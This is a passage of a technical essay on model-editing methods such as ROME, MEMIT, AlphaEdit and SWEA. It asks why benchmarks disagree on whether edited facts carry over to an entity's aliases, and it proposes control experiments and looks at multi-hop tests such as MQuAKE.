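If the names were completely separate, strengthening the edit shouldn't make it carry over to the other name until it was strong enough to affect unrelated names as well. Researchers would therefore need to ask the model about other American novelists at each strength. If it places both Clemens and Herman Melville in Dublin at s = 3, the edit has probably just become too broad to affect one without the other.

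## Why two benchmarks give opposite results on aliases

With ROME as the editor, GPT-J gave the new object for between 90.3% and 98.6% of aliases in RippleEdits, but for only 37.42% in Subject Replace. For GPT-NeoX-20B, the figures are at least 98.9% and 44.57%. Both groups ran the original ROME code with its default settings and tested one edit at a time, so the cause probably lies in the questions or in how each group scored them. The two papers document these differences:

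| | RippleEdits | Subject Replace |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that count | Only those that took hold | No such restriction described |
| Model's earlier knowledge | Must have given the original object | Check described only for multi-step questions |
| Source of aliases | Wikidata | Wikidata, or GPT-4 for subjects not found there |
| Wording around the alias | Same template as the edit | Sometimes new wording |
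| Right answer | Any name of the new object within 20 generated tokens | New object as the top prediction |

How much each difference contributes is mostly conjecture, because neither group scored its edits under the other's rules.

### Which questions count

Leaving out failed edits would barely change ROME's alias scores. Yao and colleagues report that over 99% of its zsRE edits succeeded in both models, so counting only those would raise the scores by less than half a percentage point. The effect is larger for MEMIT on GPT-NeoX, where only 77.30% of edits succeeded. Its alias score would rise from 31% to about 40%.

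The check on earlier knowledge could matter much more. Cohen and colleagues kept a question only if the unedited model answered it with the original object. For an alias, this presumably means that GPT-J had to name Tyka Nelson as a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson before the edit. A model that can do this already associates the full name with the right fact, so the check would remove many of the aliases that an edit is least likely to carry over to.

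However, their example checks a supporting fact. Before asking for a person's new siblings, they verify that the model can name the new parent's children. An alias question has no such supporting fact, so if the check covers only such facts, nearly every alias question would stay in. They report the share of questions that remained for all six kinds combined (for GPT-J, 33% in RECENT, 34% in RANDOM and 76% in POPULAR), but not the share for aliases alone.

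RECENT is a useful test case because many of its facts are newer than the models, so the models may have no original object to produce for them. A strict check on aliases would then remove most of RECENT's alias questions, and GPT-J's score of 90.3% would be based on the few that remained. If the check instead kept most of the questions, it can't have done much to raise that score.

The perfect scores in POPULAR are also suspicious. If alias questions passed the check as often as the others, GPT-NeoX answered all of roughly 3,300 correctly after ROME edits. In zsRE, the parent dataset of Subject Replace, the same model and editor scored only 95.49% on reworded questions that kept the edited name. It would be odd for an edit to carry over more reliably to other names than to other wordings, unless the check had left only easy aliases or the fixed template helped.

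Subject Replace may contain many facts that GPT-J never learned. In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025), an unedited GPT-J produced the target answer for only 6.6% of zsRE questions. The targets seem to be mostly true answers, such as Bethlehem Steel as the builder of the ship USS Leedstown. The figure also includes questions unrelated to the edits, so it is only a rough guide to what GPT-J had learned about the edited subjects. But if GPT-J learned little about a ship under its main name, it is unlikely to have learned the ship's other names.

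A rough calculation shows how much selection could explain. Suppose that 10% of Subject Replace questions would pass a strict version of RippleEdits' check, and that ROME edits reach 93.8% of those aliases, as they did in RANDOM. To produce the observed score, edits would also have to reach about 31% of the remaining aliases:

0.10 × 93.8 + 0.90 × 31.1 ≈ 37.4.

These values are plausible, so selection could explain the whole gap, but that conclusion depends heavily on the assumed 10%. Nishida and colleagues found that when Pythia-12B recalled a fact under the canonical name, it also recalled it under about 60% of redirect names. If 60% of Subject Replace questions passed the check, they alone would contribute 56 points, well above ROME's total score. Selection could then explain at most part of the gap.

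Researchers could easily test this by removing every Subject Replace question for which the unedited GPT-J fails to give the old answer under the alias, then scoring the ROME edits again. If selection is the main cause, the score should rise to near 90%.

Cohen and colleagues also average differently. They compute a score for each edit and then average over edits, so a subject with one alias counts as much as a subject with nine. If the model passes the only alias of one subject and three of the nine aliases of another, its score is 67%, although it passed only four of ten questions. Averaging this way could raise the scores if subjects with many aliases are harder. It can't explain the scores of 100%, because under either method the model must pass every question to get 100%.

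### Shared words in the alias lists

RippleEdits might be easier because its aliases look more like the edited names. For example, "Prince Roger Nelson" contains "Prince". Pohl and colleagues reproduce another record, in which the edit associates the Academy Award for Best Picture with the Wassoulou Empire and the alias is "Oscar for Best Picture". Both names end in the same three words, so their keys may be similar even if the model hasn't learned that the Oscar is an Academy Award.

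But the aliases in Subject Replace's published examples are not very different from the original names. "The Former Song dynasty" ends in the same two words as "Liu Song dynasty", and "PR domain containing 16" ends in the same number as "PRDM16". Only "ping pang" has no such overlap with "table tennis". Both benchmarks also take their aliases largely from Wikidata.

The two alias lists would have to differ enormously to explain the whole gap. Suppose an edit reaches 95% of aliases that share words with the edited name and 20% of those that don't. To produce the reported scores, 98% of the aliases would have to share words in RippleEdits, which scores 93.8%, but only 23% in Subject Replace, which scores 37.4%. The published examples are too few to rule out such a difference, but they give little reason to expect it.

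Filtering could make the alias lists differ more than their sources suggest. Nishida and colleagues found that models answer most consistently when two names are spelling variants, and less consistently for alternative names. Checking what a model knew before the edit would therefore tend to keep aliases that resemble the edited name and discard the rest. Even if both original lists shared words with the edited names to a similar degree, the aliases that RippleEdits scores might share more.

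Alias scores also differ widely within RippleEdits. Cohen and colleagues report an alias score of 100% for ROME on GPT-2 XL in POPULAR. Cao, Wang and Schütze later got 53% with the same model and editor on 120 edits from the same set, although 96% of the edits succeeded. Different alias lists can hardly explain this drop, so some other part of the procedure must be able to change the score by nearly 50 points.

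The wording around the alias may also matter. RippleEdits reuses the edit's template, so its question about the Oscar differs from the editing prompt only in the name. In two of the three published Subject Replace examples, the rest of the question changes too. For instance, the edit about table tennis uses "was formulated in", while the question about ping pang uses "that originated in".

ROME scores 95% on reworded questions that keep the same name, but this doesn't show that the wording is harmless in Subject Replace, because new wording and a new name could together cause a failure that neither would cause alone. Suppose the new object leads the old one by 6 logits on the editing prompt. If rewording reduces that lead by 3 logits and the alias reduces it by 4, the new object still leads after either change alone. With both changes, it trails by 1, and the model gives the old answer. Researchers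 could test whether the wording matters by putting each alias into the original question, with no other changes.

### What counts as a right answer

Cohen and colleagues let the model generate up to 20 tokens and accept any name of the new object that appears among them. Yao and colleagues define success more strictly, requiring the new object to be the model's top prediction. In practice, zsRE scoring is often more lenient than that definition. According to Pohl and colleagues, the scorer checks each token of the target in turn to see whether the model ranks it first. A model that gets three of four tokens right scores 0.75, even if it would have started its own answer with a different word.

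Pohl and colleagues applied both rules to the same edits, with 2,048 examples from each dataset. These are some of their results for GPT-J, in per cent:

| Questions | Scoring rule | MEMIT | Unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | Target tokens ranked first | 72.7 | 27.8 |
| zsRE | Target within 20 generated tokens | 62.9 | 6.6 |
| RippleEdits | Target tokens ranked first | 50.2 | 35.3 |
| RippleEdits | Target within 20 generated tokens | 47.5 | 54.3 |

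On both datasets, the edited model scored slightly or substantially lower under RippleEdits' rule than under the token-by-token rule. If Subject Replace used token-by-token scoring, adopting RippleEdits' rule would probably lower its alias scores and widen the gap. However, these results combine all question types, and Pohl and colleagues tested MEMIT in batches of 16 edits but did not test ROME.

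The unedited model scores 54.3% on RippleEdits, higher than MEMIT, because many of the questions have answers that should stay the same after the edit. An editor can therefore score well overall by changing nothing. Alias questions don't have this problem, since their answers should change, but it is a good reason to report the unedited model's score for each kind of question.

Different scoring rules can produce a gap as large as the one for aliases, but the largest differences come from a lenient rule that neither alias test uses. On CounterFact, MEMIT scored 86.6% under this rule, which only requires the new object to be more probable than the old one. It scored 46.2% when the new object had to appear in the generated text and 31.2% when the model had to rank the object's tokens first, a much smaller difference.

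Subject Replace's rule could be stricter than RippleEdits' if it required the whole answer to be right. A model might mention the new object only after a few other words, especially if the edit affects the alias weakly. That answer would pass in RippleEdits but fail in Subject Replace. But Pohl and colleagues found that accuracy on zsRE stopped rising after a few generated tokens. If the edited model didn't give an accepted answer almost immediately, it usually didn't give one at all.

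Accidental matches are another possible explanation. In one example from Pohl and colleagues, the prompt was "Alcide De Gasperi worked in" and the target was Rome. GPT-J wrote about his career in the Italian Parliament, then falsely stated that he was born in Rome, and the scorer counted this as a success. Such errors became more common in answers longer than about 30 tokens, but RippleEdits stops at 20. When human raters judged answers to 200 questions, exact matching at 24 tokens agreed with them 89.6% of the time on RippleEdits. Even if every disagreement were an accidental match, correcting for them would lower the scores by only about 10 points. The sample overrepresented questions where a match first appeared late in the text, so the error rate may differ for alias questions.

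The RippleEdits scores are also evidence against accidental matches being the main cause. A model is more likely to mention a famous object by chance than an obscure one. RECENT has the best-known objects, with an average of 18,634 links from other Wikipedia pages, compared with 3,065 in RANDOM and 2,136 in POPULAR. Yet ROME's alias scores are lowest in RECENT for every model. The false facts in the other sets often have objects like the Wassoulou Empire, which GPT-J is unlikely to mention without the edit.

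### Edits that reach too far

RippleEdits doesn't test whether answers for unrelated subjects stay the same, so an edit that changes those answers too could still get a high alias score. After the Best Picture edit, for example, the model might answer "Wassoulou Empire" for any award and still pass the alias question, which reuses the edit's template.

RippleEdits does measure whether the subject's other facts survive, with its Relation Specificity questions. ROME's scores on these are low, and they tend to be lowest where its alias scores are highest:

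| Model and test | RECENT | RANDOM | POPULAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, aliases | 90.3 | 93.8 | 98.6 |
| GPT-J, Relation Specificity | 60.0 | 39.4 | 22.3 |
| GPT-NeoX, aliases | 98.9 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-NeoX, Relation Specificity | 80.3 | 50.7 | 50.8 |

GPT-2 XL and LLaMA show the same pattern as GPT-J. We would expect this if stronger or broader edits both reached more aliases and damaged more of the subject's other facts. But the three sets also differ in other ways, including how famous their subjects are and whether the new facts are true. The comparison between models also counts against this explanation, since GPT-NeoX scores highest on both tests.

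Damage to other facts doesn't show that the model keeps repeating the new object. Cohen and colleagues classified 200 wrong answers from each of three models after ROME edits. In 20.5% to 27% of cases, the model gave the old object. In another 31% to 45%, it avoided the question with words such as "unknown" or "a mystery". The remaining 34.5% to 42% contained a wrong object or unrelated text, and only some of these can have been the new object. The sample also covered all kinds of question, so we can't tell from it how often the new object turned up in answers about other relations.

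ROME edits can affect a subject's other facts for a mechanical reason. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan et al., 2025) introduces S²RKE, a benchmark for testing several edits to one subject. It has 22,064 edits for 4,503 subjects, or about 4.9 per subject, compared with about 1.1 in CounterFact. In GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2 7B, locate-then-edit methods did much worse when all the edits concerned one subject than when each concerned a different one.

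Duan and colleagues then varied only whether the first and last edits in a sequence had the same subject. When the subject was the same, the first edit's final score was much lower, so the later edit had interfered with it. In another test, with two MEMIT edits to GPT-J, the keys for two facts about one subject had a cosine similarity close to 1, and the first edit succeeded much less often than when the subjects were different. Duan and colleagues conclude that these methods rely too heavily on the subject and neglect the relation.

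This helps explain the low Relation Specificity scores, because a question about any of Prince's other facts produces nearly the same key as the edited fact. But it doesn't show that an edit spreads to other names, since S²RKE uses only one name for each subject. A key that depends mostly on the subject's name could equally explain why edits fail under an alias. The S²RKE results are therefore compatible with both the high scores in RippleEdits and the low ones in Subject Replace.

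To test whether an edit reaches too far, researchers need questions that closely resemble the alias question, because a method can evidently look precise on distant questions and still change nearly every answer close to the edit. In tests by Yao and colleagues, T-Patcher changed most of GPT-J's answers about similar subjects in CounterFact but left 96.24% of answers unchanged on zsRE, where the unrelated questions come from a general question-answering dataset. The two benchmarks use different edits, which accounts for some of the difference.

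### A control with four kinds of name

Researchers could ask the same question under four kinds of name to tell whether an edit carries over because the names refer to the same entity, because they share words, or because the edit also changes answers about other entities. Suppose they edit Prince's birthplace from Minneapolis to Lisbon. A birthplace works better than a sibling because, if an edit gave Prince a second sibling, Tyka Nelson would still be a correct answer.

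They would ask for the birthplaces of Prince Roger Nelson and Jamie Starr, two other names for Prince. The first shares a word with the edit, and the second is a pseudonym he used as a record producer. They would also ask about two other people, Prince Harry, who shares the word "Prince", and Michael Jackson, who doesn't. Jackson was also a famous American musician, so if the edit spreads to similar people, it should affect him more than it would affect a chemist or a river.

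The following scores are invented. They show the percentage of such edits after which the model gives the new birthplace under each kind of name:

| What carries the edit | Prince Roger Nelson | Jamie Starr | Prince Harry | Michael Jackson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A connection between the man's names | 95 | 85 | 4 | 2 |
| Shared words | 95 | 6 | 80 | 2 |
| General overreach | 95 | 85 | 85 | 80 |
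| A mixture | 90 | 45 | 40 | 5 |

The scores for Prince Roger Nelson are nearly the same in every row, so aliases of this kind can't distinguish the explanations. If Prince's names share a representation, scores should be high for both of his other names and low for the other two men. The most useful comparison is between Jamie Starr and Michael Jackson, because neither name shares a word with "Prince". In the invented scores, the difference between them is 83 points when Prince's names are connected, but 4 or 5 when the edit spreads through shared words or general overreach.

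The difference between the results for Prince Harry and Michael Jackson measures the effect of shared words. In the mixed case, this difference is 35 points, compared with 40 for identity alone. An experimenter who saw only the 90% for Prince Roger Nelson might attribute all of it to a shared representation.

Even the pattern in the top row wouldn't distinguish a shared representation from a stored link that the model follows in a single pass.

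"Prince Harry" is a particularly strict control because it also begins with the edited name, "Prince", so it shares any advantage that "Prince Roger Nelson" gets from its first word. For other subjects, the control should share words with the edited name in the same position as the alias does. For example, "Oscar for Best Picture" shares its ending with the edited name, so "Critics' Choice Movie Award for Best Picture" is a suitable control.

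The check on earlier knowledge must be the same for all four names. Researchers should use only cases where the unedited model gives Minneapolis for both of Prince's other names, London for Prince Harry, and Gary, Indiana, for Michael Jackson. Otherwise, a low score for Jamie Starr might only mean the model had never learned who he was. Many pseudonyms would fail this check in a model as small as GPT-J, so the experiment would need well-known pairs such as Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens. About 100 edits would be enough, because the standard error on the 40-point difference in the mixed case would then be about 5 points.

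CounterFact already covers part of this design, because its neighbouring subjects play the same role as Michael Jackson. In Yao and colleagues' tests, GPT-J kept 93.61% of its answers about these subjects after ROME edits. General overreach is therefore unlikely to explain ROME's high alias scores, at least if edits behave similarly with RippleEdits' templates. The result is much weaker evidence about shared words, because the neighbouring subjects share the edited subject's original object but not necessarily any part of its name. To test the effect of shared words in RippleEdits, researchers could add a name like "Prince Harry" to each record and score it as they score the aliases.

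## Whether alias transfer describes the model or the editing method

Alias scores vary widely between editing methods, even when the model and the questions stay the same. In Yao and colleagues' Subject Replace test, GPT-J's scores ranged from about 18% to 97% across methods. Every method started from the same unedited GPT-J, with whatever connection it had between "table tennis" and "ping pang." If an alias score measured only how the model represents names, every method should have produced the same score.

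An alias score depends on the model, the editor and the pair of names, but researchers can still learn from it by varying one of these and holding the other two fixed. Suppose that ROME changes Mark Twain's birthplace in a model and the change carries over to Samuel Clemens, but in the same model a change to George Eliot's birthplace doesn't carry over to Mary Ann Evans. Since the editor is the same, the model must treat the two pairs differently in some way. But ROME's 37% on GPT-J doesn't mean that GPT-J has shared representations for 37% of aliases, because that score also depends on ROME.

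### Editors that act at different depths

The best reply is that editors get different scores because they change different parts of the network, so we could learn about the model from the pattern of scores. An edit should reach the alias if it is made after the point in the network where the two names converge, but not if it is made before, so comparing edits at many depths could show where this happens.

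The editors that Cao and colleagues tested on RippleEdits act at a range of depths. The table gives the layers each one changes, counted from zero, and its alias score in per cent:

| Editor | GPT-2 XL layers (of 48) | Alias | Llama 2 7B layers (of 32) | Alias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0 | 25 | 21 | 24 |
| MEMIT | 13–17 | 22 | 4–8 | 79 |
| ROME | 17 | 53 | 5 | 73 |
| MEGA | 31–47 | 64 | 13–31 | 64 |
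| SAKE | 47 | 70 | 31 | 63 |

In GPT-2 XL, the scores tend to rise with depth, as the reply predicts. In Llama 2, the two editors that act at the earliest layers have the highest scores. Names may converge at earlier layers in Llama 2, but the editors also differ in ways unrelated to depth. For example, SAKE and MEGA first check how similar a question is to the edited one. If it's too different, the unedited model answers, so an alias question can get the old answer regardless of which layers the editor would have changed.

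Moving a single editor to different layers is a better test. Cao and colleagues tried MEGA on four ranges of layers in GPT-2 XL, with the earliest starting at layer 15 and the latest at layer 31. Its alias score stayed between 63.8% and 64.9%, so depth made no visible difference. But the representations of an entity's names may already have converged by layer 15, and the similarity check could hide an effect of depth.

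Some of Cao and colleagues' other alias scores are hard to explain. When they changed only the MLP outputs, at most 7% of edits succeeded, yet the alias scores were between 94% and 100% for every range of layers except one, which scored 0%. In one case, no edits succeeded and the alias score was still 94%. An edit that doesn't change the answer under the edited name shouldn't change it under an alias. Scoring the unedited model on the same questions would show whether some answers count as correct without any edit.

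### Two editors in the same layers

The comparison in *SUIT* keeps depth fixed. It uses 100 edits from RippleEdits' POPULAR set, with these results in per cent:

| Editor | Logical Generalization | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Subject Aliasing | Preservation | Relation Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 21.0 | 48.2 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 59.7 |
| SUIT | 25.7 | 49.7 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 50.0 |
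| MEMIT | 18.8 | 25.6 | 0 | 13.1 | 7.4 | 22.0 |

*SUIT* uses Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Qwen2.5 7B in its main experiments but doesn't name the model behind this table. In each of the three models, MEMIT and AlphaEdit change the same layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J and 4 to 8 in the others). They also take the key from the same token and search for the new value in the same way. We therefore can't infer anything about the depth at which names converge from the 87-point gap between their alias scores.

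The two methods do write the change into the weights differently, which affects how much of it reaches an alias. For a single edit with key k, AlphaEdit adds

r kᵀP(kkᵀP + λI)⁻¹ = r kᵀP / (λ + kᵀPk)

to the weight matrix. Here r is the desired change in the output, λ is a constant, and P is a projection that removes the directions ordinary keys use. An alias with key k′ therefore receives the fraction kᵀPk′ / kᵀPk of the change at the edited name, whereas MEMIT's fraction has C⁻¹ in place of P.

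In the earlier example with k = (1, 1), an alias with the key (1, 0) received 20% of a ROME or MEMIT edit, and one with the key (0, 1) received 80%. If P removes the first coordinate, the first alias receives none of an AlphaEdit edit and the second receives all of it. Since AlphaEdit can increase transfer to some aliases and reduce it to others, it is unlikely to explain a rise from 13% to 100%.

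It's more likely that MEMIT damaged the model, since it also failed most of the Preservation questions, which use the edited name.

A separate experiment in *SUIT* shows how severe such damage can be. After 1,000 sequential CounterFact edits, all of MEMIT's scores were close to zero in all three models, even on the editing prompts themselves. AlphaEdit still produced the new object for at least 96% of these prompts. *SUIT* calls the 100 RippleEdits edits "single edits" but doesn't state whether the original weights were restored after each one. If they weren't, MEMIT could have broken the model partway through.

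Even so, a sudden breakdown doesn't fit the table well. If MEMIT had worked as well as AlphaEdit up to some point and then failed completely, each of its scores should be roughly the same fraction of AlphaEdit's, provided the kinds of question were spread evenly over the edits. The fraction is 90% for Logical Generalization, 37% for Relation Specificity, 13% for aliases and 7% for Preservation. The damage may have been partial, or something else may have gone wrong with aliases and Preservation.

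Like ROME's, MEMIT's alias score for GPT-2 XL on POPULAR differs greatly between papers. Cohen and colleagues report 100% and Cao and colleagues report 22%. Comparing two editing methods is therefore much more informative when both scores come from the same experiment.

Damage from accumulated edits can reverse which of two editors scores higher. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, edited an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. Their portability score combines alias questions with others, such as reversed relations. When they made one edit at a time, ROME scored 18.0% and AlphaEdit 8.9%. When the edits accumulated, ROME fell to zero and AlphaEdit to 7.6%. Someone who saw only the scores after accumulated edits might conclude that AlphaEdit is better at carrying edits over to related questions.

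Ren and colleagues attribute such damage to shifts in directions where a model's hidden states normally vary very little. They divide the shift that an edit causes in each direction by the normal variation there. A shift of 0.05 is negligible where states vary by 10, but five times the normal variation where they vary by 0.01. As this ratio rose over a series of edits, portability tended to fall for ROME (a rank correlation of −0.86) and MEMIT (−0.81), but not significantly for AlphaEdit. Both the ratio and the failures could have grown with the number of edits, so the correlation doesn't show that the shifts caused the failures.

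SUIT's perfect alias score is more informative than MEMIT's low one. Before making an edit, SUIT removes from the key the directions that many entities share, which it identifies from the keys of 10,000 entities. In the paper's test on the first edited layer of Llama 3, these shared directions produced only 0.35% of the squared size of SUIT's change on the CounterFact editing prompts, compared with 46% for AlphaEdit.

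If the same was true in the RippleEdits test, SUIT's edits must have reached the aliases through something more specific to each subject than being famous. This could be the model's knowledge of who the person is, or just a word the names share, such as "Prince".

### An editor that looks for the same tokens

The method in *SWEA* finds the subject by matching token numbers, so it doesn't rely on the model to recognise the subject. It stores each edit under the sequence of token numbers for the subject's name, such as "2986_6033" for San Francisco. When that sequence appears in a prompt, SWEA adds the stored vectors to the input vectors for those tokens. If no stored sequence appears, the model receives its normal input and gives the same answer as before the edit. The paper acknowledges that SWEA doesn't handle aliases, though users could add a list of them.

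So after an edit to Mark Twain, SWEA shouldn't be able to change the answer for Samuel Clemens. Yet on aliases it scored 100% with GPT-J on both POPULAR and RANDOM, and with Llama 2 it scored 100% on RANDOM and 81% on POPULAR. If the evaluation used SWEA as described, the 100% scores mean that every alias tested contained the edited name, as "Prince Roger Nelson" contains "Prince".

That would be surprising, since RippleEdits also includes aliases such as "Oscar for Best Picture" for the Academy Award for Best Picture. The check on what the model knew beforehand may have removed them. Or the evaluation may have added the stored vectors to the alias's tokens, which would have given SWEA an advantage over the other editors.

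A string-matching editor could therefore be a useful control for any alias test, although its score doesn't show how the model represents the entity. If it scores highly, an editor can handle many of the test's aliases without any connection between the names, so another editor's high score is weak evidence of a shared representation. If it scores near zero, few aliases contain the edited name, so another editor's success needs an explanation other than string matching.

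With Llama 2 on POPULAR, MEMIT's alias score was 15 points higher than SWEA's. This could mean MEMIT carried some edits over to aliases that don't contain the edited name. But SWEA might also have failed on some aliases that do contain it, for example if the words "Roger Nelson" in "Prince Roger Nelson" weakened the effect of the changed vectors for "Prince".

*SWEA* reports that removing one step of its method lowers GPT-J's alias score on RANDOM from 100% to 84%. But the reduced version's scores are identical to MEMIT's on all five criteria, which suggests a copying error.

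### New facts stated in the prompt

Suppose an in-context edit states that Mark Twain was born in Dublin, and the prompt then asks where Samuel Clemens was born. The model could connect the two names through a shared state, a stored link, or states that become similar only in the late layers. It can take the new birthplace from the prompt, so it need not use the layers that normally supply facts about Twain.

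If the model answers "Dublin" because it knows that Clemens was Twain, then it can use the identity between the two names, so they can't be completely separate. This doesn't show that the names share an internal state, or that the model uses the same weights to recall facts under each.

Even this weaker conclusion needs a control, because the model might copy "Dublin" whichever author it is asked about. In Cao and colleagues' CounterFact tests, in-context editing preserved 17% of unrelated facts in GPT-2 XL and 34% in Llama 2, compared with 86% and 91% for ROME. Researchers could give the model the same sentence about Twain and ask where Herman Melville was born. If it answers "Dublin" again, its answer for Clemens is not evidence that it connected the names.

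Ren and colleagues' results suggest that models can often use a fact better when it is in the prompt than when it is written into their weights. They tested SCR, which finds relevant text and adds it to the prompt. With single edits to the DeepSeek model, SCR's portability score was 41.9%, while no weight-editing method scored above 18.0%. The model started with the same knowledge in every case, so the weight-editing methods themselves must account for part of their lower scores. We can't tell how much of the difference came from aliases.

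### Where edits work

The reply about depth assumes that edits work best where the model stores the relevant information. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) casts doubt on this. Many researchers find a component that seems to hold a fact, then edit it to confirm that it does. But a successful edit doesn't show that the component was necessary or the best place to edit. It also doesn't show that edits work better where the evidence for a fact's location is stronger.

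The same problem arises with aliases. If an edit to layer 8 carries over to Samuel Clemens, that doesn't show that the two names converge at layer 8, because edits to layers 5 and 20 might carry over just as well.

Cao and colleagues cite Hase and colleagues' work as showing that the apparent location of a fact in an unedited model is a poor guide to where interventions will work. They therefore studied models after editing. For each attention or MLP component, they calculated

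C = log p(y | h + c) − log p(y | h),

where h is the hidden state at the end of the prompt just before the component adds its output c, and y is the new or old object. If adding c raises the probability of "Dublin" from 0.1 to 0.2, for example, C is log 2, or about 0.69. They then subtracted the value for the same component in the unedited model.

Researchers compared about 50 successful and 50 failed edits for each of four methods (ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and in-context editing). In the successful edits for all four methods, attention in the middle and late layers did the most to promote the new object, while both attention and MLPs suppressed the old one.

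ROME changes only an MLP, but attention still has to carry the new value from the subject's name to the end of the prompt, where Cao and colleagues took their measurements. With in-context editing, attention can bring the new object from the sentence that states it. Two edits can therefore show the same pattern at the end of the prompt even though the new fact came from different places.

If these editors all promote the new object in much the same way, the differences in their alias scores probably arise earlier, when the model processes the alias. Repeating the measurements on alias questions would help test this. If ROME fails for Samuel Clemens because "Clemens" doesn't retrieve the new value, attention should do little to promote "Dublin". If attention does promote "Dublin" but the model still answers with the old object, the edit carried over to the alias but was too weak to change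 the answer.

The measurements are only observational, but Cao and colleagues also changed the hidden states directly. On CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL, MEGA succeeded 99% of the time when it acted on layers 15 to 40 and 100% of the time on layers 31 to 47, but only 22% of the time on layers 0 to 25. Depth matters, but MEGA can work at many depths, some of them probably well after the model has identified the subject. Its success at a given layer is therefore poor evidence that the names converge there.

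### An edit that confuses two people

An edit can also create a connection that the model didn't have before. *Uncovering Entity Identity Confusion in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies models that accept both images and text. Its edits change whom a model recognises in a picture. For example, an edited model should answer "Donald Trump" when shown a particular picture of Joe Biden. The edit shouldn't affect questions without a picture, but edited models often answered "Donald Trump" when asked in text for Biden's full name.

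Wu and colleagues call this entity identity confusion. The model LLaVA had a confusion score of 26.1% before editing, 99.1% after fine-tuning and 97.2% after MEND. The score was 66.9% even after in-context editing, which doesn't change the weights.

The edits seem to have changed the name the model gives the person (from Biden to Trump, for example) without changing whom it recognises. Wu and colleagues showed LLaVA the picture and asked for other facts about the person, such as where he went to university. After MEND, the model gave the original person's details 92.1% of the time, compared with 92.2% before the edit.

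A similar confusion could produce a misleading success in an alias test. Suppose the model outputs "Nicholas Carminowe" when asked for the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson, after the edit that makes Carminowe a sibling of Prince. It may have learned the new relation, or it may now treat "Nicholas Carminowe" as another name for Prince and give it in answer to many questions about him. Asking for Prince's full name would help distinguish these cases.

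Wu and colleagues also provide the best evidence for the reply about depth, because they varied which layer they edited while keeping the model and editing method the same. When they fine-tuned a shallow layer of LLaVA instead of a deep one, confusion fell from 99.1% to 45.1%. With MEND, it fell from 97.2% to 59.7%. In a more detailed test with fine-tuning, confusion changed little over the first few layers and then rose steeply from the middle of the network.

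They suggest that the rise begins where the model has finished forming its representation of the person. A picture of Biden and the word "Biden" are like two names for one man. If they produce the same state in the deeper layers, an edit made there through the picture should also affect answers to questions that use the word.

But deep edits may also have changed the model's answers more broadly. Deep fine-tuning altered about 41% of the answers to unrelated text questions, compared with about 20% for shallow fine-tuning. The question used to test for confusion is also worded much like the one used to make the edit. Both ask for someone's full name, so the model might have learned to answer "Donald Trump" to any such question.

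Asking for Barack Obama's full name after each edit would help decide between the two explanations. If the model confuses only Biden with Trump, the picture and the name probably converge in the deeper layers. If it also calls Obama "Donald Trump", the rise may only show that deep edits are less specific to one person.

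## Multi-hop questions that reach the edited entity by description

A description can identify a person without using his name. After an edit that gives Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, one RippleEdits test question is who the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records are. Like the alias "Jamie Starr", and unlike "Prince Roger Nelson", this description doesn't contain the word "Prince", so it tests whether the edit carries over without the help of a shared word. But the model also has to recall who founded the label and use that fact to answer the question about siblings.

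A wrong answer is harder to interpret when the question uses a description instead of an alias, because the model may have failed to identify the entity described. Suppose a model identifies Prince from the description 60% of the time, and the edit always works when it does. It would score only 60%, even if the name and the description led to the same internal state. Researchers can check beforehand that the model knows who founded Paisley Park Records, but a model that names Prince when asked directly may still fail to identify him in the middle of another question.

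### First hop or second hop

A multi-hop question chains several facts, each called a hop. The position of the edited fact in the chain affects what the question tests. To give the professions of Prince's siblings, the model needs the edited fact first and then a fact about Carminowe. Because the question names Prince, it tests whether the model can use the new object, Carminowe, but provides little evidence about how the model represents Prince.

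To give the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, the model has to identify the founder as Prince and then use the edited fact. Only questions in this order directly test whether the edit works without the name used in the edit. Cohen and colleagues call this order Compositionality II and the reverse, where the edited fact comes first, Compositionality I.

The overall score on multi-hop questions doesn't show which step went wrong. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) describes a more informative test of GPT-J, with 240 questions where the edited fact comes first and 359 where it comes second. The test scores the edited hop, the unedited hop and the whole question separately. If the model gets both hops right but the whole question wrong, it has the facts but failed to combine them.

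### MQuAKE

*MQuAKE* (2023) introduced the most widely used multi-hop benchmark for edited models. Each question follows a chain of two, three or four Wikidata facts, at least one of which has been edited. The chains connect common entities through 37 relations. GPT-3.5 wrote three versions of each question, and a model gets credit if it answers any of them correctly. Most of the edits are false, but a separate set, MQuAKE-T, has 1,868 cases based on real changes. Most later papers use a sample of 3,000 false-edit cases, with 1,000 for each chain length.

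Before editing, GPT-J answered 40.5% of the multi-hop questions correctly. It gave the right new answer to only 7.4% after ROME edits and 7.0% after MEMIT edits, although both methods did well on direct questions about the edited facts. An earlier version of *MQuAKE* reported a similar fall for ROME, from 43.4% to 7.6%.

*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar gap for PMET, a refinement of MEMIT. On a subset of MQuAKE, 88.21% of PMET's edits to GPT-J succeeded on a direct prompt, but the edited model answered only 15.94% of the multi-hop questions correctly.

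Zhang and colleagues also scored the unedited GPT-J against the new answers, and it got 7.70% right. That score came from a separate run, so the comparison is rough, but ROME and MEMIT may have had almost no useful effect on these questions.

Prompting the model to reason step by step raised the scores to 19.9% for ROME and 11.8% for MEMIT. We'd expect this if the written reasoning sometimes contains the edited name, because the edit then applies as usual. But both scores were still less than half of GPT-J's score before the edits. Zhang and colleagues list a set of ROME scores, also with step-by-step reasoning, in which the model got 33.8% of two-hop questions right but only about 10% of longer ones. It scored 23.8% when one fact in the chain had changed and 2.6% when four had.

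These scores are only loosely related to whether edits carry over to an entity's other names. In at least 1,824 of the 3,000 cases, the first fact in the chain was edited, so the question names an edited subject. A model could fail many of these questions even if its edits reached every alias and description.

### Errors in the benchmark

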